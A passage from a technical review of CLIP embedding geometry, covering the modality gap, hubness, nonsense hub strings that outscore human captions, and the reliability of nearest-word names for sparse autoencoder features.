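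The choice of reference images also matters, because m contains whatever they have in common. If they all show dogs, "dog" rightly has a high mean score, and the image-specific part of its score will be near zero for a typical dog photograph. Ranking by d·t alone would then lower the right word's rank.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found the same word-dependence from another direction. They moved image and class-name embeddings towards each other along the gap vector by equal amounts. If each side moves by α times the gap vector, the score of class t changes by

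−α(Δ·t) + terms that are the same for every class

Classes with the lowest Δ·t therefore gain the most. The researchers tested this on ten classification datasets, moving each side by half the gap so that the means would meet. On every dataset, classes with a larger predicted advantage tended to gain more predictions. The rank correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and averaged 0.80.

These gains were often errors. At the correction strength that gave the lowest accuracy, five classes in each dataset received an average of 67% of the predictions that went from right to wrong, though a few of the datasets have only ten classes. When Sato and colleagues moved each side by half the gap and then subtracted the class-dependent term from the scores, predictions became less concentrated in all ten datasets, and most of them regained part of the lost accuracy. This intervention shows that the term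 helps to cause the concentration, which a correlation alone could not have shown. It is not surprising that the recovery was only partial, because the researchers rescaled the embeddings to length 1 after moving them and the formula ignores that step.

Both experiments used lists of ten to a thousand class names. A concept vocabulary is much longer, and many of its words are near-synonyms or loosely related terms with similar scores. Small differences in offset should therefore have more chances to affect which word comes first in naming, though the size of the effect would have to be measured.

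### When the score itself matters

A shared offset is harmless only when words are compared with one another for the same image. Some uses of CLIP, such as CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption fits an image, compare a score with a fixed number instead. According to *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with zero. A gap that lowered all cosines by 0.1 would lower every positive CLIPScore by up to 0.25 without changing which of two captions scores higher, unless both scores fell to zero. Someone who accepted only captions scoring above 0.7 would then reject more of them.

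Differences between words also affect thresholds. *VIRO* (2026), a system that locates an object in a picture from a phrase describing it, has to decide whether a region shows a given object at all. Labels such as "person" and "car" typically get higher CLIP scores than labels for rare or specialised objects, so a single cutoff would be too lenient for some labels and too strict for others. The system therefore uses a separate threshold for each label, based on that label's highest scores on a collection of 5,000 cropped objects.

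*Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) covers a related case, in which a user types a word and the software marks the matching parts of a three-dimensional scene. The method averages the word's 1,000 highest similarities to parts of the scene and subtracts half that average from all of the word's scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the order of the parts for that word. It does affect which parts are marked, because the method then accepts only those where the word outscores a set of generic reference words by a fixed margin.

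The same distinction applies to a cutoff for withholding doubtful labels. With a cutoff of 0.275 on the raw cosine, the wrong label "Tuesday" in the first example would pass at 0.28. If "Tuesday" were not in the vocabulary, the correct label "dog" would come first but be withheld at 0.27.

The other case is a list that mixes images with texts, where the gap changes the order even if it affects all texts equally. Suppose the query is a text and the average coordinates along v are 0.41 for images and −0.41 for texts. The constant term is then −0.17 for an image candidate and +0.17 for a text candidate. It no longer cancels, and it raises every text's score by 0.34 relative to an image's. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for "Mountain Fuji" that ranks a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this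 is a great paper".

To isolate the effect, one experiment replaced text documents with screenshots of the same text. Search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 when all documents were text. It fell to 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, because the few remaining texts took the top places in the results. When every document was a screenshot, search quality rose to 0.36. The model could evidently read the screenshots, so the drop came from mixing them with text. A simulation that gave every screenshot a similarity of zero produced almost the same curve of search quality against the share of screenshots.

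Sharma and Saxena traced the problem in their mixed lists to the single direction v. Removing v from all the embeddings raised the average retrieval score from almost zero to 0.2160. Removing the second principal direction raised it only to 0.0013, and removing random directions had no effect. Ordinary naming avoids this problem because every candidate is a word, but it would return if someone added example pictures to the vocabulary and ranked them with the words.

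## Why do some words score highly for almost every image?

A word scores highly for almost every image when its embedding points in roughly the same direction as the mean image embedding. This gives it a high average score across images, and in a large vocabulary even a modest advantage can put it near the top for many unrelated images. Such a word is called a hub. The measurements of hubs below come from image search, caption scoring and zero-shot classification, and none of them counts how often single words appear as labels for neurons or features.

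### Anisotropy raises all scores, hubness favours a few items

Anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone, sets the general level of the scores. The average cosines and modality gap that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP imply that an image and an unrelated caption typically have a cosine of about 0.15 rather than zero. Reading 0.15 as a weak match would therefore be a mistake, but a baseline that all words share does not change their ranking.

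Hubness describes how unevenly items appear among the nearest neighbours of other items. A space can be anisotropic without having hubs. For example, embeddings spaced evenly around the rim of a narrow cone would all have clearly positive cosines with one another, but each would have the same average similarity to the others and would be a nearest neighbour equally often.

The standard measure is the k-occurrence count, N_k, which is the number of queries that have a given item among their k nearest neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, applied it to points within one dataset. In naming, the queries are images and the items are words. The average count depends only on k and on the numbers of images and words, so the sign of hubness is the shape of the distribution, which Radovanović and colleagues summarise by its skewness:

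S = average of (N_k − μ)³ / σ³

Here μ is the mean of the counts and σ is their standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few items have very high counts. Antihubs are items that appear in few lists or none.

Take six made-up photographs, two of dogs and one each of a boat, a cake, a clock and a tree. Suppose that each photograph has the right word in first place and "Tuesday" in second. With k = 2, the counts are:

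| Word | Count | Count minus mean | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 6 | 4 | 64 |
| "dog" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "boat" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "cake" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "clock" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "tree" | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The cubed deviations average 10 and the squared deviations average 3.33, so σ = 1.83 and the skewness is 10 / 1.83³, or about 1.64. With k = 1, "dog" has a count of 2, "Tuesday" has 0 and the others have 1, so the skewness is zero. So a word that is a hub in longer lists may never rank first, which matters because most published counts use the top 10 or 15.

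### Why points near the mean become hubs

Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. For normally distributed points and ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions (rank correlation 0.62).

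Dimension alone is not enough. As Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* summarises their explanation, hubs also need some centrality in the data, meaning that some points lie closer to the centre than others. The squared distance between an item x and a query q shows why this helps. With the data mean at the origin, it is

‖x − q‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2x·q

For a given query, ‖q‖² is the same for all items. The term ‖x‖² is the item's squared distance from the mean. It doesn't change with the query, so an item near the mean has an advantage for every query. Only x·q depends on how well the two match.

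In two or three dimensions, how well an item matches the query usually decides which item is nearest, because some of the 10,000 points lie right beside the query, closer than any central point. In 100 dimensions, the same number of points leaves almost all of the space empty. No item is close to the query, and most are nearly at right angles to it as seen from the mean, so being central matters much more. Suppose two items lie at right angles to each other as seen from the mean, at squared distances of 80 and 120 from it. If the data are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every dimension, the more central item is closer to 92% of random queries.

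The argument changes for cosine similarity because it ignores length. In the experiment by Radovanović and colleagues, normally distributed points centred on the origin were the visible exception under cosine distance, with no marked skewness. Points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each dimension did produce hubs under cosine distance. These points all lie on one side of the origin, and their average cosine is about 0.75. The contrast suggests that cosine hubs depend on the data being off-centre. Anisotropy and hubness are thus different effects, but anisotropy allows hubs to form.

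### From central points to over-used words

When images are the queries, the centre that matters is the mean image embedding m. A word t of length 1 has the mean score

m·t = ‖m‖ cos(m, t)

Since ‖m‖ is the same for all words, the word at the smallest angle to m has the highest mean score. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, prove more generally that no vector has a higher average cosine with a set of images than one pointing in the direction of their mean. A word near the centre of the vocabulary is not necessarily a hub for images, because the modality gap separates that centre from the centre of the images.

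The gap also increases the advantage of a central position, because it separates even correct matches. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports average cosines for ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and audio in one space. The centre of the text queries has an average cosine of 0.454 with those queries, while images and their own captions average 0.311. An item at that centre would therefore outscore the typical correct match.

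Probably no ordinary word lies exactly at the image mean, but a long vocabulary magnifies small differences in mean score. Suppose each word's scores across images follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation for all words. The best of 20,000 independent words would typically score about four standard deviations above the average. A word with an average mean score reaches that level for roughly 1 image in 32,000. A word whose mean score is one standard deviation higher reaches it for 1 in 740, about 43 times as often. Real word scores are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a longer list raises the score needed to win, which increases the factor by which a higher mean score multiplies a word's chances.

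### Which texts lie near the mean

CLIP's embeddings are off-centre in the way that cosine hubs seem to require. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined a 512-dimensional CLIP model's embeddings of MSCOCO images and captions before rescaling to length 1. Images and captions each form a thin shell, with nearly all embeddings at about the same distance from their modality's mean and none close to it. The shells are ellipsoids rather than spheres because the embeddings vary more in some dimensions than in others. Neither shell is centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the mean is 0.94 times the shell's size for images and 1.03 times for text, and a few coordinates with large, steady values account for most of that distance.

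To describe where an item sits on its shell, Levi and Gilboa define its conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the other items in a reference set of the same modality:

C(vⱼ) = average of cos(vⱼ, vₖ) over all k ≠ j

Computing conformity directly requires comparing every pair, but it is almost exactly proportional to the cosine between the item and the mean, with a correlation of 0.9998 for both images and captions. The constant is about 0.71 (their main text prints its inverse, as noted in their appendix). This agrees with the average text cosine of 0.51 from Liang and colleagues, since the constant should be the square root of that average.

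Here, "close to the mean" means at a small angle to it, because every point on the shell is about equally far from the shell's centre. The captions with the smallest angles describe common scenes, while exotic captions have larger angles. Similarly, high-conformity photographs show scenes that could be found anywhere, and low-conformity ones often show a distinctive person or object.

Levi and Gilboa attribute this to the training loss. A caption for a common scene may fit several images in a batch, but the loss treats only one of them as correct. A caption near the mean is moderately similar to many images, so it avoids a large penalty for any one of them. A simulation with a shell of 1,000 random vectors showed that the mean has this advantage when the shell is off-centre. When the shell was centred on the origin, the mean vector was hardly more similar to the points than an extreme point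 was. When the shell was moved away from the origin, the mean vector had a much higher average similarity.

This account is plausible, but its evidence on common themes is mostly examples. Conformity measures similarity to the rest of the dataset, so it cannot serve as an independent count of how often a theme occurred in training.

A text's conformity measures its similarity to other texts, so a text with high conformity may still have a low mean score across images. In the mean-score formula, m·t = w·t + Δ·t, high conformity implies a high w·t, but a strongly negative Δ·t could cancel it. Levi and Gilboa also measured whole captions, and the embeddings of single words may be arranged differently. Their results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that generic words score highly for many images.

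### Hubs among images

Some of the clearest counts for CLIP are of images as search results. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the captions in a test collection as queries and counted how often each image appeared in a caption's top 15. The counts had an extremely long tail, with a few images appearing in very many lists and many others in almost none.

*TowerBridge* (2026) measures how much such images contribute to errors in 21 CLIP models. It defines hubs as images with k-occurrence counts at or above the 95th percentile, roughly the top 5%. In the median model, 28.1% of failed text-to-image searches on MSCOCO landed on one of these hubs, and for one of OpenAI's models the share was 41.2%. A share above 5% is expected because hubs appear in more lists by definition, but these shares are several times larger.

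Both studies rank images for a fixed text, whereas naming ranks words for a fixed image. The hubs in these studies therefore come from the images' offsets, not the words'. The results show that CLIP's space has hubs, but not that any particular word is one.

Encoders other than CLIP also have this problem. *GICDM* (2026) reports hubness in the embeddings of four image encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without captions, and in CLAP, an audio encoder. Of the image encoders, DINOv2 had the fewest dimensions and the least hubness. This fits the argument that hubness increases with dimension, although the encoders also differ in other ways.

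### Hubs among captions

*SPECS* (2025) provides indirect evidence of hubs among captions, in a retrained model rather than in CLIP itself. To score long captions better, the researchers trained a CLIP-style model to raise a caption's similarity to its image with each correct detail and lower it with each wrong one. On Urban-1k, a set of images with long captions, this training reduced accuracy at finding the right caption for an image from 75.8% to 0.3%, but reduced accuracy at finding the right image for a caption only from 77.0% to 69.8%.

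The researchers attribute the decline to caption embeddings that are too similar to many images. They do not list these captions or count how often each appears, but the asymmetry supports their explanation. If some captions score highly for every image, they will come out on top whenever captions are ranked for an image. When images are ranked for one of these captions, its high mean score raises every image's score equally and doesn't change their order.

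For each of ten ordinary CLIP-style models, Deguchi and colleagues searched for the string with the highest average similarity to a set of MSCOCO photographs, then tested it on new ones. The strings are mostly nonsense. One begins "today color photo" and continues with word fragments and symbols. Yet the string scored higher than the human caption for 52.1% to 90.0% of the test images, depending on the model. On nocaps, which has more unfamiliar objects, the range was 35.4% to 71.1%, so part of the advantage depends on the kind of photographs used in the search.

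For one OpenAI model, the average cosine similarity with images was 0.34 for the hub string and 0.30 for human captions (the published CLIPScores of 0.842 and 0.759, divided by 2.5). Based on the similarities Liang and colleagues measured, a vector in the direction of the mean image would average about 0.69. The hub string thus goes only a small part of the way to the image mean, but that is enough to score higher than most correct captions.

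In a search test, adding one copy of the string to the MSCOCO captions lowered the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 50.5% to 44.2% in the same OpenAI model, and from 70.4% to 41.1% in the worst-affected model. Adding even 1,000 copies of a randomly chosen caption did not change the OpenAI model's share.

These strings were found by deliberate search, so they show how bad a hub can be rather than how common hubs are. The training loss may explain why nonsense scores so highly. If a normal caption scored highly for every image, it would often be a high-scoring wrong answer during training, and the loss would push its score down. Strange strings rarely occur as captions, so training rarely lowers their scores in this way. The same may be true of isolated words in a concept vocabulary, but Deguchi and colleagues did not test single words.

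### When a frequent word is the right word

A high count is not always an error, since a word may appear often because what it describes is common in the images. Lin and colleagues use a distinction that Tomašev and colleagues introduced for data with class labels. An item's appearance in a query's list of neighbours is good if the item and the query belong to the same class, and bad otherwise. A bad hub is an item with exceptionally many bad appearances.

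A word's appearance in a photograph's top ten is good if the photograph shows what the word names, and bad otherwise. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 photographs show people, and that "person" is in the top ten for 480 photographs, 440 of which show people. It then has 40 bad appearances. If "Tuesday" is in the top ten for 120 photographs, none of which has anything to do with Tuesdays, it has 120 bad appearances. "Tuesday" is therefore the worse hub, but a correction based on total counts would penalise "person" more, because it appears four times as often.

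Lin and colleagues found that in CLIP, good neighbours were concentrated at lower counts, while many of the images with very high counts were bad hubs. To find matches missing from the dataset, they treated an image as relevant when CLIP's text encoder gave its original caption and the query very similar embeddings. The division into good and bad therefore depends partly on CLIP's own similarity scores.

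The closest evidence on words comes from class names in zero-shot classification. Sato and colleagues measured how unevenly CLIP distributes its predictions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class receives the same number and approaches 1 when one class receives them all. In Caltech101, a dataset with very unequal class sizes, the coefficient is 0.402 for the true labels and 0.416 for CLIP's predictions. The unequal class sizes could therefore account for nearly all of the concentration in CLIP's predictions. Further training with the CLIPRefine method raised the coefficient to 0.427 and accuracy from 85.70% to 87.09%.

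Across the stages of that training, accuracy was higher when concentration was higher, with a correlation of 0.80. When the researchers divided each class's predictions by its true number of images, the correlation became −0.98. Lower accuracy was associated with predicting classes more often than they appeared, but not with predicting common classes often. The same adjustment would work for a concept vocabulary only if someone had labeled the images' content without using CLIP.

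Some words are correct for every image and still make poor labels. "Photo" is true of every photograph. It appears in two of the three hub strings that Deguchi and colleagues print, and the third contains "photographer". They suggest that such terms are common in CLIP's training captions. Every appearance of "photo" on a set of photographs would be good by the definition above, but the word doesn't help distinguish one photograph from another.

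### What cosine similarity leaves out

Rescaling every embedding to length 1 also discards information. Levi and Gilboa found that, before rescaling, the longest caption embeddings in MSCOCO belong to unusual captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". Length could therefore help flag texts that describe no particular content, but cosine similarity ignores it. Using raw dot products instead would not easily fix this, because the extra length would raise these texts' scores wherever the cosine is positive.

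Cosines can also mislead when a model has learned from unnormalized dot products. Take an image embedding (1, 1) and a text embedding (1, 1), which have a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 for all images and dividing it by 10 for all texts gives (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). The dot product is still 2, so a loss based only on dot products is the same for both versions, but the cosine has dropped to 0.20. CLIP's loss uses the cosine, so the same change would alter it. However, the loss only includes cosines between the images and captions in its training batches, and many words in a concept vocabulary seldom appear alone as captions.

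## Do the nearest words name a sparse autoencoder feature correctly?

The nearest word often fits an SAE feature when the feature's decoder direction is close to that word. But many features have no close word, and in one SAE with 6,144 features, only 140 names passed a strict filter. One reason seems to be that CLIP-style models encode the same concept in different directions for images and text. The user study and the filter below give direct evidence about naming. The evidence on directions comes from comparing SAE features with one another, and the tests of remedies mostly measure retrieval and classification.

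### The nearest-word rule

Rao and colleagues name each feature with the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder direction. Their equation has "arg min", which would select the least similar word. This is evidently a mistake, because their text and the caption of their overview figure both describe choosing the closest word.

Their formula for the SAE leaves out the fixed offset, so if only feature c is active, the reconstruction points exactly along its decoder direction, d_c. The argument for the rule is that d_c is therefore where CLIP would place an image containing only c's concept, and that CLIP's training should have put such an image near the word for that concept.

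Leaving out the offset has a side effect, though. The decoder directions must then also rebuild the mean image embedding m. Averaged over many images, a good reconstruction requires

Σ (average activation of c) × d_c ≈ m

The dot product of the right-hand side with m is positive, so the decoder directions must, on average, point partly towards m. This favours words with a high mean score, as also happens when the vector to be named is an image. If an SAE has an offset, it can store m there and use its decoder directions to describe departures from the mean. The size of the effect depends on the SAE and has to be measured.

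The rule also needs an SAE that works on the final embeddings. *Sparse CLIP* notes that most SAEs for CLIP use an inner layer of the image encoder. A direction from an inner layer is not yet in the shared space, so comparing it directly with word embeddings has no clear meaning.

### What people thought of the names

Rao and colleagues give examples of named features such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the images that most activate each feature fit its name across four datasets. They chose these examples from features with a high cosine to their assigned word, so the images show the naming method at its best. Their user study covers a wider range of features.

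For the study, Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 features by alignment, their term for the cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its assigned word. They then drew five features at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they took nine individual neurons from CLIP's image embedding, three with high scores, three with middle scores and three with low scores. They named these neurons with CLIP-Dissect, a method based on activations on many images instead of a direction.

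For each of these 24 items, participants saw the assigned word and a grid of twelve images. The grid held the four most activating images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, a collection of scenes and a collection of captioned web pictures. Participants rated two statements from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"):

1. The images share a concept that a person can understand.
2. The word describes that concept accurately.

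Respondents could answer "Not Applicable" to the second question if they saw no common concept. In the worked examples at the start, a grid of yellow things with the word "yellow" received high marks on both questions. A grid with no clear theme and the word "specified" received a low mark on the first and "Not Applicable" on the second. The researchers ran the survey internally and received 22 responses.

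In the researchers' plots of the ratings, SAE features scored higher than CLIP neurons for consistency and generally higher for name accuracy. Consistency fell as alignment fell in both groups, and the SAE features with the lowest alignment scored poorly, which suggests that some of them match no concept people recognise. A few features had consistent images but an inaccurate name. The researchers suspect that the single-word vocabulary lacked a suitable entry for these features.

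The cosine therefore gives some indication of whether a name is useful. Beyond that, the study supports only modest conclusions, since each alignment group contains just five SAE features. The comparison with neurons changes both the unit and the naming method, so the better names may be due to cleaner features rather than the nearest-word rule. Participants also saw the proposed word beside the images, which could have suggested a theme. Every grid came with its own assigned name, so the ratings don't measure how readily people would have accepted a plausible wrong name.

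Rao and colleagues ran a smaller test with known answers on SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs in which people have labelled 102 attributes. They used these attributes as the vocabulary, merged features that received the same name, dropped those with weak alignment, and checked whether the remaining features were active on the right photographs. The named features scored 18.3 out of 100 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct attributes divided by the number that are either labelled or predicted. For example, if a photograph has ten labelled attributes and the method predicts ten, getting three right gives a score of about 18.

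Comparing photographs directly with attribute words by ordinary CLIP similarity scored 22.0, slightly better than using the named features. An earlier method in a similar setting scored 15.7. A low score can come from a wrong name or from a correctly named feature that misses many relevant photographs, and this test doesn't separate the two.

### Few names pass a strict filter

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the nearest-word rule to a new kind of SAE and then discarded doubtful names. Their "Matryoshka" SAE learns to reconstruct each embedding several times, starting with a few of its most active features and adding more each time. The version they used for their analyses has 6,144 features for embeddings of 768 numbers. Their vocabulary consists of frequent single words from the captions that Bhalla and colleagues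 used.

A name had to meet three conditions:

- The cosine between the decoder direction and the word is above 0.42.
- This cosine is more than twice that of the second-best word.
- Each feature keeps only one word, the one with the highest cosine.

In the main model, 237 features met the first and third conditions, and 140 (2.3% of all features) met all three. Larger SAEs did not have more valid names. One with 12,288 features had 132, and one with 24,576 had 121. SAEs that allow fewer active features per image did somewhat better, with up to 238 valid names among 6,144 features, while the least sparse one had 8.

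These counts understate how many features have a good name. The vocabulary contains variants such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a feature for blue could fail the second condition because all three words fit it well. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the SAE has learned few concepts. They also inspected the top words by hand. One of their examples is a feature named "smile", with a cosine of 0.59, and nearly all the pictures and captions that activate it most involve smiling.

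Still, some features without a valid name activate strongly. In the main model, Zaigrajew and colleagues found 21 very strong activations (above 15) on ImageNet's validation images, and only 8 of them belonged to features with a valid name.

The thresholds also depend on how the researchers prepared the vectors. Before training, they subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings, and they preprocessed the vocabulary the same way. This affects the second condition, because adding the same amount to two cosines changes their ratio. Cosines of 0.50 and 0.20 have a ratio of 2.5 and pass, but if a shared baseline adds 0.20 to both, the ratio drops to 1.75 and the name fails.

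The SAE's encoder subtracts a learned offset from every input, so it would be consistent to subtract it from the word embeddings too. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did so, even the best cosines reached only about 0.15 to 0.20. None of these would pass a cutoff of 0.42, so an absolute cutoff means little unless the preprocessing is also specified. They chose not to subtract the offset from the word embeddings, after finding that the choice left the best-matching feature unchanged for over 95% of words. Naming instead ranks words for each feature, so this check, which ranks features for each word, doesn't quite establish that the names stay the same.

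### Features that respond to one modality

Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on images alone, so nothing in its training encouraged a feature to respond to words. One might hope that an SAE trained on both images and captions would learn features for "dog" that are active for the picture and the text alike. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested this on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which is not a contrastive model. They trained the SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of MSCOCO images and captions, and gave each feature a modality score:

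average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on captions)

A feature scores near 1 if it is active almost only for images, near 0 if it is active almost only for text, and 0.5 if both activate it equally. In all four models, almost every feature scored near 0 or 1.

Even so, many of the features' directions are nearly at right angles to the part of the space that distinguishes images from text, so most of what they encode could apply to either. Such a feature can still activate almost only for images because the gap is large. Suppose images and texts lie 0.82 apart along one direction, and a feature's encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with it. Images then have an advantage of 0.82 × 0.2, or about 0.16, in activating this feature. Since only a few features can be active at once, that may be enough to exclude nearly all captions.

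The result means that an image feature for dogs may have a separate counterpart for the word "dog". The nearest-word rule does not use this counterpart, because it compares words only with the image feature.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that many features depend on the training run. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed, and paired the most similar feature directions between runs. The average similarity of the pairs was 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 features with the highest average activation, which account for about 99% of all activation. A name for one of the other 3,500 or so features may therefore describe a feature that other runs would not reproduce, even if the name fits the images that activate it.

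### One concept in two directions

Having separate image and text features for the same concept would hardly matter if both pointed the same way, because they would have the same nearest word. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They trained one SAE on MSCOCO images and another on the captions, each with 8,192 features. For each pairing of an image feature with a text feature, they calculated how strongly the two activations correlate across matching images and captions. A high correlation suggests that both features represent the same concept. They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two decoder directions.

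One image feature and one text feature both respond to baseball, and their activations have a correlation of 0.67. The cosine distance between their directions is 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen has a distance of 0.50. Across all features, more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer in direction, but even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the distances were centred well above zero. The pattern appeared in CLIP, three similar models and larger versions of all four.

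A cosine of 0.58 is still far higher than chance would produce, and it doesn't have to lead to a wrong name. Naming requires only that the right word be closer than the others. The risk comes from the part of the image direction that the text direction does not share. If φ is the image direction for baseball, ψ is the text direction and r is a direction at right angles to ψ, then

φ = 0.58ψ + 0.81r

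and the score of a word t is 0.58(ψ·t) + 0.81(r·t). Take some made-up values. "Baseball" has a dot product of 0.50 with ψ and 0 with r, for a score of 0.29. "Stadium" has 0.30 with ψ and 0.20 with r, for a score of 0.34, and comes first. Among the text embeddings, "baseball" is clearly the better match for the concept, but r reverses the order.

Some of the measured distance may come from the method, because an SAE only estimates the directions, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found that these estimates vary between runs. For heavily used features, the similarity between seeds is 0.92, a distance of 0.08, so random variation would not explain a distance of 0.42. It might for rarely used features. However, the two studies used different models and settings. A cleaner control would train two SAEs on the same modality and measure the distance between their matching features. With a correlation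 of 0.67, the features could also differ in content, for example if one responds to players and the other to the game.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be larger for rare concepts. Under their assumptions, each concept contributes to the similarity of matching images and captions in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs. Contrastive training then rewards aligning common concepts more than rare ones. If so, the nearest-word rule would be least reliable for unusual features, which are often the ones researchers most need to name.

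### Why one shared offset cannot repair the mismatch

The gap vector is a single offset between all images and all texts, and subtracting each modality's mean removes it. Lee and colleagues' model shows what remains. It assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths zᵢ, but that concept i has the direction φᵢ in images and ψᵢ in text:

x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σ zᵢψᵢ

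Write z̄ᵢ for the average strength of concept i over the dataset. The gap vector is then

Δ = Σ z̄ᵢ(φᵢ − ψᵢ)

and after mean-centring, the difference between an image and its caption is

Σ (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)(φᵢ − ψᵢ)

Centring therefore subtracts only the average amount of each concept's mismatch. Suppose baseball has a strength of 1 in one photograph and an average strength of 0.01 over the dataset, since few photographs show it. Its mismatch has a weight of 1 before centring and 0.99 afterwards.

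Subtracting one vector directly from every image feature's direction wouldn't work either, unless φᵢ − ψᵢ were the same for every concept. For directions of length 1, the length of this difference is the square root of twice the cosine distance. This length is 0.92 for baseball and 1.00 for policemen, so no single vector can equal both differences. The differences can also point in opposite directions and cancel in the average, which would make the image and text means coincide even though every concept still had two directions.

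Some of the mismatch may be shared across concepts. Lee and colleagues do not mention centring the embeddings before measuring the distances. Their SAEs have bias terms that can absorb each modality's mean, but some of the modality gap may remain in the decoder directions and add to every distance. Removing it would bring all the pairs somewhat closer but would not remove the part of the mismatch that differs from concept to concept. This is consistent with Sharma and Saxena's finding that images and texts usually remain distinguishable after centring.

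Lee and colleagues also prove that a gap implies a mismatch for at least one concept. They define a gap as an average cosine below 1 between an image and its caption, which is true of any real model. The proof assumes that captions contain everything the images do. If a caption leaves out the background of a photograph, the two embeddings can differ even when every shared concept has a single direction. The measured distances are therefore better evidence for the mismatch than the proof is.

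### Matching two separate autoencoders

The same model explains why a shared SAE tends to learn single-modality features. If the SAE has enough features for all the directions, it minimizes reconstruction error by representing φᵢ and ψᵢ separately. With too few features, it merges directions that are close in angle, which may belong to different concepts.

Two earlier papers, by Kaushik and colleagues and by Dhimoïla and colleagues, add a term to the training loss that rewards a feature for being active on both an image and its caption. Lee and colleagues prove, for a single concept, that once this term is strong enough, the SAE replaces the concept's image and text directions with one halfway between them. When those two directions have a cosine of 0.58, as for baseball, the halfway direction misses 21% of the squared length of each. It could still be useful for naming, because its cosine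 with the text direction is 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the image direction.

Their own remedy keeps the image and text directions separate. They train one SAE on images and one on text, calculate the correlation between the activations of each image feature and each text feature, and pair the features with a standard matching algorithm that maximizes the total correlation. The matching renumbers the text features without changing any direction.

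They compared the methods on CLIP, training on about 2.8 million image-caption pairs and using the same total number of SAE parameters for each. In the retrieval tests, they ranked captions and images by the similarity of their feature activations. The table gives the reconstruction error on MSCOCO, the share of MSCOCO searches in which a correct match ranked first, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

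| Method | Error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the loss of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with the loss of Kaushik and colleagues | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

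Matching more than doubled retrieval scores compared with the best shared SAE, without raising the reconstruction error. The loss function from Kaushik and colleagues did slightly better than matching on ImageNet, and matching's lead in retrieval narrowed when the SAEs could use 64 features per input instead of 32. All these scores are low for CLIP, so the sparse activations lose much of the information that connects images with text, whichever method is used.

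Another of their experiments comes closer to naming, but it goes from words to image features. For each of 80 object categories, they chose the text feature whose activation rose most in captions that mention the object. They then added the decoder direction of its matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 images without the object, and used the altered embeddings as queries in an image search. The search found images of the object more successfully with matched SAEs than with either of the added losses. The matches must therefore have been right often enough to turn a word into a useful image direction.

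To name an image feature this way, one would find its matched text feature and take the words that activate that text feature most. This avoids comparing an image direction with words, but it can introduce other errors. The algorithm pairs features one to one, so it may assign a text feature to an image feature that has no real counterpart in text. Correlation can also pair concepts that merely occur together, such as a baseball player in the pictures and a bat in the captions.

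### Training sparse features jointly

*Sparse CLIP* avoids the matching step by building sparse features into CLIP itself. The researchers added a ReLU after the last layer, so that no embedding entry can be negative, and made the embeddings 72 times longer, with 55,296 entries. They then trained the model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss. Each entry serves as a feature, and in the main version about 365 of them (0.66%) are active for a typical input.

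An image and its caption now use the same list of features, and the loss gives them a reason to share. Since no entry is negative, the dot product

x·y = Σ xᵢyᵢ

can grow only through features that are active in both. A feature that is active only for images adds nothing to any image's similarity with its caption. An SAE trained after the fact has no such incentive, because its loss rewards reconstruction alone.

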